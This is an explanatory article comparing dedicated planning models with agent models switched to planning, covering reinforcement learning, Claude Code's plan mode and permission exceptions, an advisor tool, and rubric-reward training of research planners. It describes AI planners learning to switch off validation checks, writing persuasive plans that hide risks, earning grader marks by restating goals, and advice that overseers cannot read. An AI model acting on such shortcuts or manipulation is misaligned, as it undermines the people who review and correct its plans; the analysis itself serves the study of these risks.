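# Dedicated planning models versus agent models reused as planners

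## Two ways to build an AI planner

An AI planner is a system that takes a goal and writes the steps for reaching it. The person, program or other model that carries out those steps is called the executor. Most new planners are language models, and a developer can build one in two ways. The first is to train a model to write plans and use it only for that, which makes it a dedicated planner. The second is to take the strongest model available, usually one that has learned to operate software by trial and reward, and tell it to stop after writing the plan.

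The choice matters because rewarding a model for the results of its own actions can teach it unwanted habits along with skills, such as continuing a task when it should stop. A dedicated planner might lack those habits, but it might also write worse plans. Researchers have seldom compared the two directly, so most of the evidence comes from experiments on related questions.

The word "agent" has no agreed meaning. In 2025 Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, settled on "LLMs calling tools in a loop to achieve a goal". He complained that OpenAI's press material defined an agent much more vaguely, as a system that can work independently on a user's behalf. Willison's definition is more useful here because it describes something a developer can train a model to do.

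### One request, two planners

A company wants to move its customer database to a new system over a weekend, and it asks for a plan. It gets this:

1. On Friday at 20:00, block all changes to the old database and take a full backup.
2. On Friday night, restore the backup on a spare machine to prove that it works.
3. On Saturday, copy the records across and compare the two systems table by table.
4. On Sunday at noon, the operations manager reads the comparison and decides whether to switch over or go back.
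5. Keep the old database, locked against changes, for thirty days.

Suppose a dedicated planner and an agent checkpoint both produce this exact text. A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, saved at one point in training. An agent checkpoint is saved after action training, which is reinforcement learning where the model acts in an environment and is rewarded for the outcome of its own actions. Here the agent checkpoint runs in planning mode, a setting that instructs it to produce a plan and make no changes. The harness, the software that supplies a model's prompts, tools and permissions, may also block changes. The coding tool Claude Code has a plan mode like this.

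If the plan's text and the executor are the same, the weekend should go the same way whichever model wrote the plan. The models can differ in what they do before and after writing it. Before writing, the agent checkpoint may have opened configuration files and found a billing job that writes to the database every Saturday. A developer can give a dedicated planner the same read-only access, but the planner may have had little training in using it.

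Suppose that on Saturday night one table fails the comparison and the company asks for a revised plan. One model might write "stop and call the operations manager". Another might propose reloading the table with the validation rules off. If someone loosens the permissions in the harness, the agent checkpoint has the training to run its own revision. The company could not have predicted any of this from the first plan. It would need to see many plans, including some for weekends when something goes wrong.

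### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes text as input and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In pretraining, developers run it over an enormous body of text and adjust its weights to make the actual next tokens more probable, by lowering the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) over all the tokens xₜ. That text includes database manuals and accounts of failed migrations, so pretraining gives the model a lot of information relevant to the company's problem. But the model may still respond to a request for a plan by writing another request, because that is also a plausible continuation.

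In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects requests paired with good answers and trains the model to reproduce those answers.

Reinforcement learning needs no example answer. The model makes attempts, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more probable, to raise the expected score E[R(y)] over the model's attempts y. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, compared learning by prediction to a cake, supervised learning to the icing and reinforcement learning to the cherry on top, because prediction draws vastly more feedback from each example (quoted in Byrnes, 2019, *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*). Reinforcement learning has since become a considerably larger part of how developers train models.

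The developer chooses what a score measures. An outcome reward scores only the end result of an attempt, however the model reached it. Suppose a model attempts the migration eight times on a test copy of the database, and three attempts end with every record intact. Those three score 1 and the other five score 0, for an average of 0.375. In one common form of the calculation, training then raises the probability of every token in the three successes, with a weight of 1 − 0.375 = 0.625, and lowers the probability of every token in the failures, with a weight of 0.375. If one of the successes switched off a validation check that was slowing it down, it still scores 1, and training reinforces that shortcut as much as the careful steps around it. If such shortcuts often lead to success, the model will take them more often.

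In the same post, Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, contrasted reinforcement learning with pretraining. A pretraining update changes the model so that it would have been more likely to predict a fixed piece of data correctly, so the model gains nothing by arranging for easier data to arrive later. Byrnes later became less confident of this. Reinforcement learning, however, optimises the model's knowledge of the world together with its means of acting on it.

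### Capability and disposition

A model may be able to do something (a capability) without tending to do it (a disposition). A database engineer, for example, knows how to delete an audit log but would not normally do so. To measure a capability, evaluators try hard to get the model's best performance, because a failure is informative only after real effort. To measure a disposition, they count how often the model does something unprompted across many situations, including awkward ones.

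An agentic disposition is a tendency a model learns in action training, such as pressing on to finish a task or working around obstacles. Worrying tendencies may also have other sources. *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics* describes a disposition to self-modify that may arise in any long-term planner if its environment is open enough.

A model that only writes plans can show a disposition only in the text of those plans. It might give the executor administrator rights for the whole weekend "to avoid delays", or set the threshold for rolling back so high that nobody would ever reach it. A reviewer can catch these choices, but only if they know enough about databases to see that they are unnecessary.

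A model's capability and its dispositions overlap. Testing the backup by restoring it on a spare machine takes both knowledge and a habit of checking, which the model may have learned from attempts that failed because it didn't check. If good planning consists partly of such habits, a developer cannot simply keep the capability and discard the dispositions.

### Four signals that can shape a planner

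Four kinds of training signal can teach a model to plan, and developers often combine them.

| Signal | What training favours | In the database case |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of written plans | Text like the plans that people or other models have written | The model learns to reproduce an engineer's plan for an earlier migration |
| Approval of the plan's text | Text that earns a high score from a reader who does not run it | A grader checks for a backup, a point of return and a named decision-maker |
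| An executor's results | Text that leads whoever follows it to succeed | A second model attempts the migration on a test copy, and the planner's score depends on the state of the data |
| The model's own actions | Actions that end in success | The model runs the commands on the test copy itself |

A rubric reward is a score from a grader that works through a list of requirements. An executor reward is a score that depends on how well an executor does with the plan. The last row of the table is action training.

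Each training signal has a different weakness. Imitation passes on the blind spots of whoever wrote the examples. Approval favours plans that read well, but such plans can still fail when carried out. An executor's results show whether a plan worked, but collecting them requires a test database and many attempted migrations. The results also mix up the quality of the plan with the skill of the executor, since a strong engineer can rescue a poor plan. Rewarding the model for its own actions teaches it most directly what works, but is also the source of agentic dispositions.

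Whether a planner is a separate model and whether it has been trained on outcomes are independent questions. A developer could fine-tune an agent checkpoint on written plans and deploy it only as a planner. It would be a separate model, but one already trained to act. Another developer could train a dedicated planner from a pretrained model with executor rewards. That planner would never have queried a database itself, yet real outcomes would have shaped its plans. An ordinary chat model trained only on imitation and approval can also write plans alongside its other tasks, though it is neither separate nor trained on outcomes. Readers therefore learn little from the label "dedicated planner" unless they also know which checkpoint the model started from and how its plans were graded.

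### Planning as a service, and the objection to it

Writers on AI safety have argued about "tool AI" and "agent AI" since at least 2012. The version of the argument most relevant to planners is in Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler proposed that very capable AI could consist of many services, each doing a bounded task, and that planning could be one of them.

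Drexler's worked example is engineering design, which he treated as a planning task because it fits limited means to limited ends. One component talks with the client, and another translates between the conversation and a technical specification. The core of the system is a loop that generates candidate designs, simulates them and scores them against the specification. People then review the designs and decide whether to build them. Drexler conceded that this system looks just like the classic picture of a dangerous agent, because it models the world, makes plans and talks to people. But he argued that no component has the job of improving its own structure or steering the world at large. He also did not consider human review an obstacle, because finding out what people want is part of designing anything.

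Drexler also addressed the worry that a planner might manipulate the people it advises. He recommended that training score each plan only on how well it works once adopted, so that the planner gains nothing by being persuasive. For example, a candid plan for the database move might succeed 90% of the time if adopted, but list risks that lead the company to reject it half the time. A glossy plan that leaves out the risks might succeed 70% of the time if adopted, and be adopted 95% of the time. If training scores the planner on completed moves, with a rejected plan counting as zero, the glossy plan scores higher, at 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.665 against 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.45. Under the score Drexler recommended, the candid plan wins by 0.90 to 0.70. He warned, however, that developers who compete for users will tend to favour advice that appeals over advice that works. The same risk applies to any planner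 whose plans are graded only by a reader.

Drexler's report offers limited guidance on whether to use a dedicated planner or a reused agent, because he defined services by their task and said much less about how the model performing it was trained. He argued that reinforcement learning is compatible with the services model, and that even agents trained in human-like environments can provide useful, bounded services, though he saw particular risks in that case. An agent checkpoint in planning mode might therefore qualify as such a service. His later essay *The Open Agency Model* (2023) keeps the same division of labour, in which generative models propose plans, critics help to select them and separate agents implement them.

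Scott Alexander, who reviewed the report in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019), liked the idea but doubted it would last. He thought agents might be easier to train than services. If developers train good general reasoners by having them practise in simulated worlds, much as the Go program AlphaGo practised against itself, the reasoners could also develop agent-like drives. Alexander also expected eventual pressure to build agents, because a system that hands its plans to a person for review gets less done. The essayist Gwern had argued at greater length that tools tend to become agents.

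On 30 August 2019, three days after the review, Byrnes objected in a forum discussion of it that nobody knows how to build a useful AI that models the world and forms intelligent plans without being an agent. He counts a system as an agent if its model of the world includes its own outputs and it chooses those outputs partly for their effects. Unlike Willison's definition, this one doesn't involve tools, so a program that only prints text can be an agent. Byrnes suggested testing for agency by asking whether the system would use an odd, unobvious way to manipulate the people reading its text, if one existed.

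By this definition, a planner that learns from executor rewards is under some pressure to become an agent, since training favours whatever text has the best consequences. Imitation creates much less of that pressure, and Byrnes hoped in 2019 that learning by prediction might produce a planner that was not an agent. Language models have since partly fulfilled that hope. A pretrained model with some fine-tuning on examples can write a serviceable migration plan without having been rewarded for the results of its plans. The argument now is about whether such plans are good enough to be useful for hard jobs.

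Byrnes had given up on this approach by 2021. He concluded that hard questions call for reinforcement learning, because a model has to learn how to break a problem down and when to abandon a dead end. This is a reason to reward a model for solving problems, but it doesn't settle whether the reward has to come from the model's own actions. The model might learn the same thing from a grader's score or from the results when an executor carries out its plan.

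## What changes when an agent model is switched to planning

When a developer switches an agent model to planning, the model keeps its weights from action training. The switch changes the text the model reads, the tools it can call and the actions the harness will carry out. How the result differs from a dedicated planner depends on how strictly the harness restricts the model to planning and whether habits from action training appear in the plans.

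### Inside Claude Code's plan mode

Claude Code is made by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The software developer Armin Ronacher had hardly ever used its plan mode, so he read the implementation to see what he was missing (*What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?*, 2025). He expected the tools to become read-only, but he mostly found a rather short prompt.

Either the user or the model can start planning mode, because the model has a tool for entering it. The harness then adds an instruction to the conversation saying that the user does not want anything carried out yet. The model "MUST NOT make any edits", except to one file that holds the plan, and can otherwise run only read-only tools. This instruction takes priority over all others, and the harness adds reminders of it as the session goes on. The system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of every conversation,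 stays the same.

The added text also lays out four phases of work. For the weekend database move they would go roughly like this:

1. **Understanding.** The model reads the code connected with the request and asks the user questions. This is where it could come across the Saturday billing job.
2. **Design.** The model hands its findings to subagents, which are further model sessions that each take on part of a task, and asks them for a detailed plan.
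3. **Review.** The model reads the most important files itself, compares the plans with what the user asked for, and clears up open questions, such as who may decide to go back to the old system.
4. **Final plan.** The model writes the plan to the file, short enough to scan but detailed enough to carry out, with the paths of the files that need changing.

In the last phase, the model has to include only its recommended approach in the plan. That makes the plan quicker to read, but the company might never learn that the model had considered spreading the move over two weekends.

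The plan is an ordinary text file in a folder that belongs to Claude Code. The model appears to edit it with the same tool it uses on source code, which is one reason the harness can't remove that tool. When the plan is ready, the model calls an exit tool, which reads the plan from disk instead of taking it as input and shows it to the user for approval.

Ronacher thought a user could get much the same behaviour by pasting similar text into a normal session, apart from the approval screen. He also noticed little difference in how the model used its tools in plan mode and in regular work, though he had tested this only a little and thought his own style of prompting might explain the similarity.

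### What the harness blocks

In December 2025, Ronacher could find nothing beyond the prompt that stopped the model from editing files while planning. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code now blocks edits until the user approves a plan. There is a large exception for interactive terminal sessions in which the user has made it possible to bypass permissions. The model is still told not to edit, but if it tries, the edit goes through. Ronacher normally runs Claude Code with all permissions granted, so he may have seen an early form of this exception. Anthropic may also have added the blocks after he wrote.

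Shell commands (commands typed to the operating system) need separate treatment because a planner has good reasons to run some of them, such as to count the rows in a table. Anthropic currently handles them as follows, and the first row that fits a session applies.

| Session | File edits before approval | Shell commands before approval |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive terminal, bypassing permissions is possible | Run without asking | Run without asking, with a few exceptions such as deleting the home directory |
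| Auto mode is available and switched on for planning, as it is by default | Claude Code blocks them | A second model reviews them and blocks those it rejects |
| Any other session | Claude Code blocks them | Commands outside a built-in read-only set need the user's approval |

The reviewing model is a classifier that blocks a long list of actions by default, including production migrations and commands with a flag that disables a safety check. If the planner tried to start the company's migration early, or to reload a table with its checks switched off, the classifier would probably stop it.

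An instruction is weaker than a block, especially in a long session. Harnesses shorten old conversation to fit the amount of text a model can read. Anthropic warns that this can remove a limit the user set in conversation, such as "wait until I review before deploying", and recommends a permission rule to anyone who needs a hard guarantee. Plan mode's repeated reminders should make such a loss less likely.

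Other developers restrict the tools directly. According to *What is Plan mode?*, the coding assistant Continue allows only read-only built-in tools in this mode, so the model can't edit files or run terminal commands. This limit is firmer, but it also blocks harmless commands that would have improved the plan. Continue still leaves all MCP tools available. These connect the model to outside services, some of which can make changes.

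These restrictions don't cover what the plan contains. If the model writes "reload the failed table with the validation rules off" as a step, the harness accepts it because the mode permits writing to the plan file. The user has to catch that step. They can edit the plan, send it back with comments, or approve it and either review each edit or let the work run in auto mode.

After the user approves the plan, the model starts work immediately, normally with the whole planning conversation still in its context. An optional setting clears that conversation first. If the user started the session with permissions bypassed, approving the plan also turns off further permission prompts, so a single keypress can switch the model from planning to executing with almost no restrictions.

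### Planning with one model and executing with another

Anthropic's *Model configuration* describes a Claude Code setting called `opusplan`, which uses Opus in plan mode and then switches to the cheaper Sonnet for execution. Anthropic recommends Opus for complex reasoning. After the switch, Sonnet has to process the conversation again because it can't reuse the computation stored when Opus processed it.

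When Claude Code plans with Opus and carries out the plan with Sonnet, Opus is still an agent model rather than a dedicated planner, even though it never carries out its own plan. Anthropic has trained Opus to act, and the same weights run as an agent whenever a user selects Opus for the whole job. Only the settings divide the work between the two models. For example, if an organisation's rules exclude every version of Opus, Claude Code uses Sonnet for the planning as well.

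In Anthropic's advisor tool, released in April 2026, a cheaper executor such as Sonnet or Haiku runs the whole task and consults a stronger model when it meets a decision it can't reasonably make (*The advisor strategy*, 2026). The stronger model returns a plan, a correction or a signal to stop. It never calls tools or writes anything for the user.

In Anthropic's *Advisor tool*, the executor calls the advisor without passing it a question. Anthropic's server sends the advisor the full transcript, including the user's instructions, the definitions of the executor's tools and every result so far. The advisor has a separate system prompt and usually writes 400 to 700 tokens of advice. The server discards the advisor's reasoning and passes only the advice to the executor.

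In the database case, Sonnet would copy the records and find that one table fails the comparison. It would call Opus, which would see the failed comparison in the transcript and might reply that Sonnet should stop and call the operations manager. Opus itself would have no way to reload the table.

Anthropic published results for this arrangement with Opus 4.6 as the advisor. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a test of fixing problems in software, Sonnet 4.6 with an advisor scored 2.7 percentage points higher than Sonnet alone and cost 11.9% less per task. Anthropic averaged five trials of 300 problems, so the gain is about eight problems per trial. But the two setups differed in more than the advisor. Sonnet used extended reasoning only when it worked alone, and the version with the advisor used a prompt that Anthropic had written for the purpose. Some of the saving may come from turning off extended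 reasoning.

The result for Haiku is stronger. On BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, Haiku 4.5 scored 19.7% alone and 41.2% with an Opus advisor. Extended reasoning was off in both cases. The gap is too large to be explained by chance over 1,266 questions. Haiku with an advisor still scored 29% below Sonnet alone, but cost 85% less per task.

The timing of the advice also matters. In further tests, Anthropic added a reminder that pushed executors to consult the advisor on their second turn. On tasks where they would otherwise have waited until at least the seventh turn, the reminder lowered performance by 3 to 4 points. Anthropic's explanation is that a very early call gives the advisor little information and can replace a better one later. A planner without tools depends on information that others have already gathered. The benefit of advice also shrinks as the executor's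 ability approaches the advisor's.

All these scores measure how well an executor does with advice from an agent checkpoint. They show that an agent model can be a useful planner even when it can't act. Anthropic didn't include a dedicated planner in the comparison. The tests graded the executor's final work, so they don't measure how often the advice recommended a shortcut.

Developers can't always check this. They can read the advice when the advisor is the older Opus 4.8, but when it is Opus 5.5, their program receives the advice encrypted and only the executor gets the readable text. In plan mode, a person sees the plan before anything happens, whereas an executor can act on encrypted advice that no one outside Anthropic can read.

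### One policy in two contexts

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible output in each situation. For a language model, the situation is its context, meaning all the text in its input. With weights θ, context c and output y, the policy is π_θ(y | c).

An agent model samples its output from π_θ(y | c_act) when it acts and from π_θ(y | c_plan) when it plans. The weights θ are the same, and only the context c differs. The harness also sets which actions are allowed in each context and blocks all others.

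With `opusplan`, π_θ(y | c_plan) produces the plan, and another policy, π_φ, which uses Sonnet's weights φ, acts with that plan in its context. With the advisor tool, the advisor's context consists of its own system prompt and the quoted transcript, and it can take no actions. The advisor can have the same weights as the model it advises. For high-stakes tasks, Anthropic's *Escalate hard decisions with the advisor tool* suggests pairing Opus with a second Opus that reviews its work.

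The set of permitted actions limits what the model can do, but only the weights and the context directly determine which plans it tends to write. The important factor is therefore how closely the planning in c_plan resembles the planning the model does for itself in c_act. In Claude Code, Ronacher found the same system prompt in both contexts, and the files and most of the tools are also the same. The advisor's context differs more from c_act, because the advisor has a different system prompt and receives the work as a quotation.

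### How action training can shape a plan

Agents usually write plans during action training too. Before it runs a command, a model may produce a few lines about what it means to do and what it will try if that fails. The reward arrives at the end of the episode, and a standard policy-gradient update applies it to everything the model wrote:

∇J(θ) = E[ (R − b) · Σₜ ∇ log π_θ(yₜ | hₜ) ]

Here J is the expected reward, R is the reward for one episode, and b is a baseline such as the average reward. Each yₜ is a token the model generated, and hₜ is all the text before it, including the output of earlier commands. The sum gives tokens in commands and tokens in plans the same weight, R − b. If an episode's reward is above the baseline, the update raises the probability of its planning text as well as its actions.

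In the eight practice migrations, each of the three successes has a weight of 0.625 and each failure −0.375. Suppose the model began four attempts by writing "if a table fails the comparison, stop and report it". In one of these, no table failed and the migration finished. In the other three, a table did fail, and the model stopped as planned and scored 0. In the remaining four attempts, the model wrote "if a table fails the comparison, reload it with the validation rules off". Two of these ended with every record in place, and two ran out of time.

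The total weight is 0.625 − 3 × 0.375 = −0.5 on the cautious sentence and 2 × 0.625 − 2 × 0.375 = +0.5 on the shortcut. So the update makes the model less likely to plan to stop and more likely to plan to switch off the checks, even though both sentences are only plans.

The same thing holds in general. Let p be the probability that the model writes the shortcut, q_s the success rate after the shortcut and q_c the success rate after the cautious plan. The expected reward is p·q_s + (1 − p)·q_c. If the model's preference for the shortcut is a number z, with p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), then

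dJ/dz = p(1 − p)(q_s − q_c).

With the numbers from the example, this is 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.25) = 0.0625, so training pushes z upward. The direction depends only on which plan earned more reward. If the developer also gave full reward for stopping correctly, q_c would rise to 1 and the result would be −0.125, so training would teach the model to plan for a stop. Action training can therefore make a model more cautious or more reckless, depending on what the developer rewards.

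The reward puts no direct pressure on the plan, however, if the developer leaves the planning tokens out of the loss, the quantity that training minimises. In the formula, this means multiplying each term of the sum by mₜ, which is 1 for action tokens and 0 for planning tokens. Some indirect pressure may remain, because the update to the action tokens changes weights that the model also uses for planning. There is also no direct pressure if another program supplied the plan, since the model generated none of it. If the plan makes no difference to the outcome, q_s equals q_c and the expected push is zero.

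Anthropic's product documentation covers prompts and permissions, not the loss, so it doesn't settle whether the argument applies to Claude.

There is also a gap between the two contexts. The update changes the plans that the model writes while acting, but a user in plan mode gets plans from π_θ(y | c_plan). After a small training step of size η in the direction g, the log-probability of a given plan y in planning mode changes by about

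η · g · ∇ log π_θ(y | c_plan),

where the second dot is the inner product of two vectors. If the weight changes that favour a shortcut during action would also favour it during planning, the product is positive and the habit carries over. If those changes have nothing to do with planning mode, the product is close to zero. Similar contexts make carry-over more likely, but the formula doesn't give its size.

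The policy-gradient argument describes how action training could affect plans, but the size of the effect in current products is unknown because hardly any measurements have been published. Ronacher's remark about plan mode is one user's impression, and it concerns tool use rather than the content of plans. To measure the effect, researchers could give the versions of a model from before and after action training the same few hundred requests for plans, then count the steps that skip a check or ask for more access than the job needs.

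### Why an agent's plans may still be sound

A well-written planning prompt might bring out careful plans from a model that takes shortcuts when it acts, because a model's behaviour depends heavily on its context, and a request for a plan is a different context from a task to finish. Even small changes in wording can have an effect. Anthropic found that an advisor follows instructions much more reliably when they address it directly than when they describe what it should do in the third person.

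How well this works will vary from model to model. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, a report for the coding tool company Cursor, Lin noted that GPT-5.6 Sol seemed more sensitive to literal and emphasised wording than the other models in the tests. It also fell into runaway spirals, which the others didn't. An instruction in capital letters, like the one in Claude Code's plan mode, may affect two models quite differently. A prompt may also hide a tendency without removing it from the weights.

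Developers also use supervised fine-tuning and training on approval, which include many conversations where a person asks for advice and then acts on it without the model. A request for a migration plan resembles those conversations, so thorough training on giving advice could influence the model's plans more than the practice migrations do.

Some habits that agents learn are also useful in a planner. Anthropic describes its Fable models as investigating before they act and checking their work more often than smaller models do, though it gives no figures. A planner with those habits would be more likely to look for the billing job.

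Lin reports that when Cursor had large groups of agents build a database program, the agents had learned not to touch core code, even when it needed to change. Lin attributes this habit to their experience of working with people in existing codebases. It was a nuisance for Cursor because the program was new and its early design had to keep changing. The company with one customer database and one weekend would probably welcome it. A dedicated planner trained only on written plans would be this careful only if the examples showed such care or the grader rewarded it.

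Lin's account comes from observing the system in use. Cursor did not compare the agents with versions of the same models from before action training, so where the habit came from is an educated guess. The habit can also make a plan worse. If the old database has a fault in its basic structure, a planner that avoids changing the core may propose workarounds instead of the repair the company needs.

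Cursor dealt with the problem by changing the agents' rules, without changing the models' weights. An agent may now make a small, focused core change outside its own area if it judges the change worthwhile, with a comment explaining why. Other parts of the program then fail to build, and the agents responsible for them find the comment and adapt their code. If permission in the context is enough to make a model less cautious, a developer who wants a cautious planner can't assume it will stay cautious under every prompt.

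## Training planners without running their plans

A developer who doesn't want to rely on a prompt to keep a planner cautious can try to train one that has never been rewarded for acting. Such a planner still needs feedback on its plans, and the easiest source is a grader that reads a plan without carrying it out. For many jobs, such as designing a clinical trial, this is also the only practical source, because nobody can run eight versions of the trial to find out which plan was best.

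In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), working mainly at Meta, trained language models to write scientific research plans. They rewarded the models only for the text of the plans and did not run the plans.

### Goals and rubrics from published papers

Training of this kind needs thousands of goals, each with its own marking scheme, and experts are too expensive to write that many. Goel and colleagues took both from published papers, since a paper already records a problem and what its authors did to solve it. They processed each paper in three steps:

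1. Llama-4-Maverick, a language model made by Meta, read the paper and described up to three new insights in it.
2. For each insight, the same model wrote a research goal describing the situation the researchers had faced, including their constraints. It also wrote 15 requirements for a good plan and a reference solution based on the paper.
3. Claude-4-Sonnet cut the 15 requirements to 10, checked the material against a set of quality rules and kept the best of the three candidates.

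This produced 6,872 training goals from machine learning papers and 6,573 from preprints in eight quantitative subjects, as well as a medical set.

One of the goals is to improve the documentation that language models read when they use software tools. Some items in its rubric repeat constraints from the goal, such as requiring a fully automatic method. Others add requirements the goal leaves out, such as a rule for when to stop revising. A rubric for the weekend database move might likewise combine the company's stated requirement, "finishes by Monday morning", with one it didn't state, "restores the backup on a spare machine first".

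### How a plan gets its score

The grader is a copy of the model from before training, and its weights stay fixed while the planner's change. It can usefully grade the planner because it is given the rubric and the reference solution, which the planner never receives, and checking a plan against a rubric is easier than writing a good plan without one.

For each rubric item, the grader finds the relevant part of the plan and checks it against seven general guidelines. These include whether the plan is detailed enough to carry out, has overlooked flaws or takes more effort than necessary. An item counts as satisfied only if the grader finds no violation. Models small enough to run locally were often too lenient as graders, so the grader is prompted to list the plan's weaknesses first.

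The reward is

reward = (items satisfied ÷ items in the rubric) − 1{format violated},

where the last term is 1 if the plan breaks the format rules and 0 otherwise. A plan that satisfies 7 of 10 items earns 0.7. The main format rule limits the plan to 750 words, though the model may reason at greater length beforehand. If the same plan ran to 900 words, it would earn 0.7 − 1 = −0.3. In early experiments without this limit, plans grew much longer, because longer plans cover more items and model graders tend to favour length.

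The planner writes eight plans for each goal, and training favours those that score above the group's average, as with the eight practice migrations. Here, however, the score depends only on the text.

### What the experts preferred

Goel and colleagues tested the result by recruiting 25 machine learning experts, from graduate students to senior practitioners, to compare plans for 100 goals. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote one plan for each goal before rubric training and one after. Three experts judged each pair, with 45 minutes for each judgement, or 225 hours in all.

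| Criterion | Judgements favouring the trained model |
|---|---|
| Overall usefulness | 70.0% |
| Meets the goal's requirements | 77.1% |
| Soundness of the investigation | 72.5% |
| Likely to lead to better results | 73.4% |
| Clear to execute | 43.7% |
| Feasible, without needless steps | 36.4% |

The average overall score rose only from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10, but the experts consistently preferred the trained model. On goals where all three agreed, they chose it 31 times and the original twice. They also rated 84% of the rubric items as necessary for a good plan, which suggests that the automatic extraction worked well.

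Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the 73.4% for better results is a forecast by experts. It is still better evidence than the study has for other fields, where three language models judged the plans. Training raised the rubric scores they gave by a relative 12% to 22%. But the same models agreed only weakly with the human experts on which machine learning plan was better, at 0.297 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also disagreed with each other. Gemini-2.5-Pro preferred the trained model's medical plan overall 69.1% of the time, and Claude-4-Sonnet only 28.5%.

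Training on medical goals also raised the rubric scores of machine learning plans by 15%. The planner probably learned general habits, such as being thorough and specific, more than medical facts. The 2026 conference version of *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* adds that experts preferred the trained model's plans to those of Grok-4-Thinking, a much larger model, for 59.6% of goals.

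### Imitating written plans

Goel and colleagues tried supervised fine-tuning on the reference solutions before settling on rubric rewards. They ran this and several other tests on a smaller, 4-billion-parameter model and used Claude-4-Sonnet to score the plans.

| Training given to the 4B model | Rubric items satisfied |
|---|---|
| None | 12.0% |
| Imitation of the reference solutions | 3.4% |
| Rubric rewards from a 4B grader | 21.7% |
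| Rubric rewards from a 30B grader, with a penalty for drifting from the original model | 23.3% |
| Rubric rewards from a 30B grader, without that penalty | 29.7% |
| The 29.7% method without goal-specific rubrics | 20.9% |
| The 29.7% method without the general guidelines | 19.8% |

The reference solutions scored 24.1%, far higher than the model trained to imitate them. The model did learn to predict such solutions, as its loss on unseen examples fell from 1.984 to 1.127. But it mostly learned their style, even starting with the same word, and it began to miss requirements stated explicitly in the goal. In the database case, the equivalent would be a plan that reads like an engineer's but finishes on Tuesday, contrary to the goal.

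A likely reason is that imitation training rewards the model for matching one particular plan token by token, although many other plans would work. Most of those tokens affect only the wording, so a model can greatly lower its loss by getting the wording right, even if it gets the few tokens that decide whether the plan meets the deadline wrong.

The examples were also poor because Llama-4-Maverick left out important details when it summarised the papers. The result is therefore weak evidence about training on full plans written by experienced engineers.

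Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *PaperGym*, got a milder result with different reference answers. Imitation raised the average score on five benchmarks by 0.87 points for a 1.7B model and 0.58 for a 4B model, but lowered it by 0.96 for an 8B model. Imitation therefore doesn't always ruin a planner, but it didn't help much in either study. All these models could already answer requests. A raw pretrained model can't do so reliably, so it would have more to gain from imitation.

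### When the grader stops being a good guide

As Goel and colleagues trained the 30B planner, the frozen grader's scores kept rising. Claude-4-Sonnet's scores for the same plans also rose at first, but stopped keeping pace around step 120. The later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have led the frozen grader, the weaker of the two, to score them too highly.

The researchers therefore used the checkpoint from step 100 for their main results. They could do this because they had a stronger model to check against. A developer training the strongest model in existence would have to ask human experts instead.

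Even with early stopping, the plans' scores on cost and effort improved under the frozen grader but worsened under Claude-4-Sonnet. The decline fits the judgment of the experts, who rated the step-100 model below the original on feasibility.

### Would running the plans have helped?

Anyone carrying out a plan would soon notice whether it is clear and feasible. Suppose an executor completes each step with probability 0.97, and the project fails if any step fails. A ten-step plan then succeeds with probability 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.74. Adding four useless steps lowers this to 0.97¹⁴ ≈ 0.65, so a planner rewarded for results would learn to leave them out.

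Rewarding a planner for results doesn't always train it to avoid useless or unclear steps. If a useless step can fail without harming the project, it only wastes time, and the planner won't learn to drop it unless the reward penalizes wasted time. A skilled executor can also make an unclear step work, so the reward may not penalize the planner for writing it.

The experts found both faults just by reading the plans, and Claude-4-Sonnet detected the rising cost the same way. Goel and colleagues suspect that their training grader was bad at judging cost and effort. If so, a better grader could fix much of the problem without running the plans.

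The rubric may also be partly responsible, because a list of ten requirements encourages a planner to add something for each. Three language models compared plans from two 4B planners, one trained with the full reward and the other on the general guidelines alone. They judged the full-reward planner's plans more feasible only 16.2% of the time.

Training on rubrics does not necessarily make plans less practical. In a test by Wang and colleagues, a model judge compared plans from three versions of a 1.7B model. It rated plans from the version trained on their rubrics best for clarity and feasibility in 54.6% of comparisons, and plans from the untrained version best in 14.3%.

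A planner can learn things from execution that no reader knows, such as that the Saturday billing job locks a table the migration needs. The human study could not detect this kind of missing knowledge, because the experts were also only reading. The 36.4% for feasibility therefore doesn't measure how much a planner loses by never seeing results. The loss could be smaller or much larger.

### Marks for repeating the question

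Wang and colleagues found another weakness in earlier rubrics. If the goal and the rubric come from the same parts of a paper, a planner can earn marks by paraphrasing the goal. They gave a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, each question with its rubric and asked which items it could infer from the question alone. It identified 31.3% of the items in the machine learning set built by Goel and colleagues and 34.1% in their preprint set.

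That is about three items in a rubric of ten. Suppose the company asks for a move that takes one weekend and loses no records. A planner could write "all work will finish by Sunday night with no records lost" and earn two marks without explaining how to meet either requirement.

A strict grader would not award those marks, and the guidelines in the earlier study forbid claiming to handle something without doing so. Such items are also worth having, because a plan that ignores the stated deadline is a bad plan. The flaw is serious mainly when the grader is lenient, as the small graders in that study tended to be.

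PaperGym reduces the overlap by drawing each question only from a paper's goal and background, and the reference answer only from its method and experiments. The share of items that DeepSeek-V4-Flash could infer from the question fell to 3.7%. The dataset covers 20,000 papers in computer science, physics and economics. PaperGym's reward weights question-specific criteria at 0.7 and general criteria at 0.3, so a plan that meets 60% of the specific criteria and 80% of the general ones earns 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.66.

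Wang and colleagues also used the rubric in an earlier stage of training, in which a copy of the model that didn't see the rubric learned to match the token probabilities of a copy that did. This gives the planner feedback on every token, whereas a rubric reward is a single number for the whole plan. Rubric rewards alone raised an 8B model's average score from 33.7 to 35.9, and using both stages raised it to 38.6.

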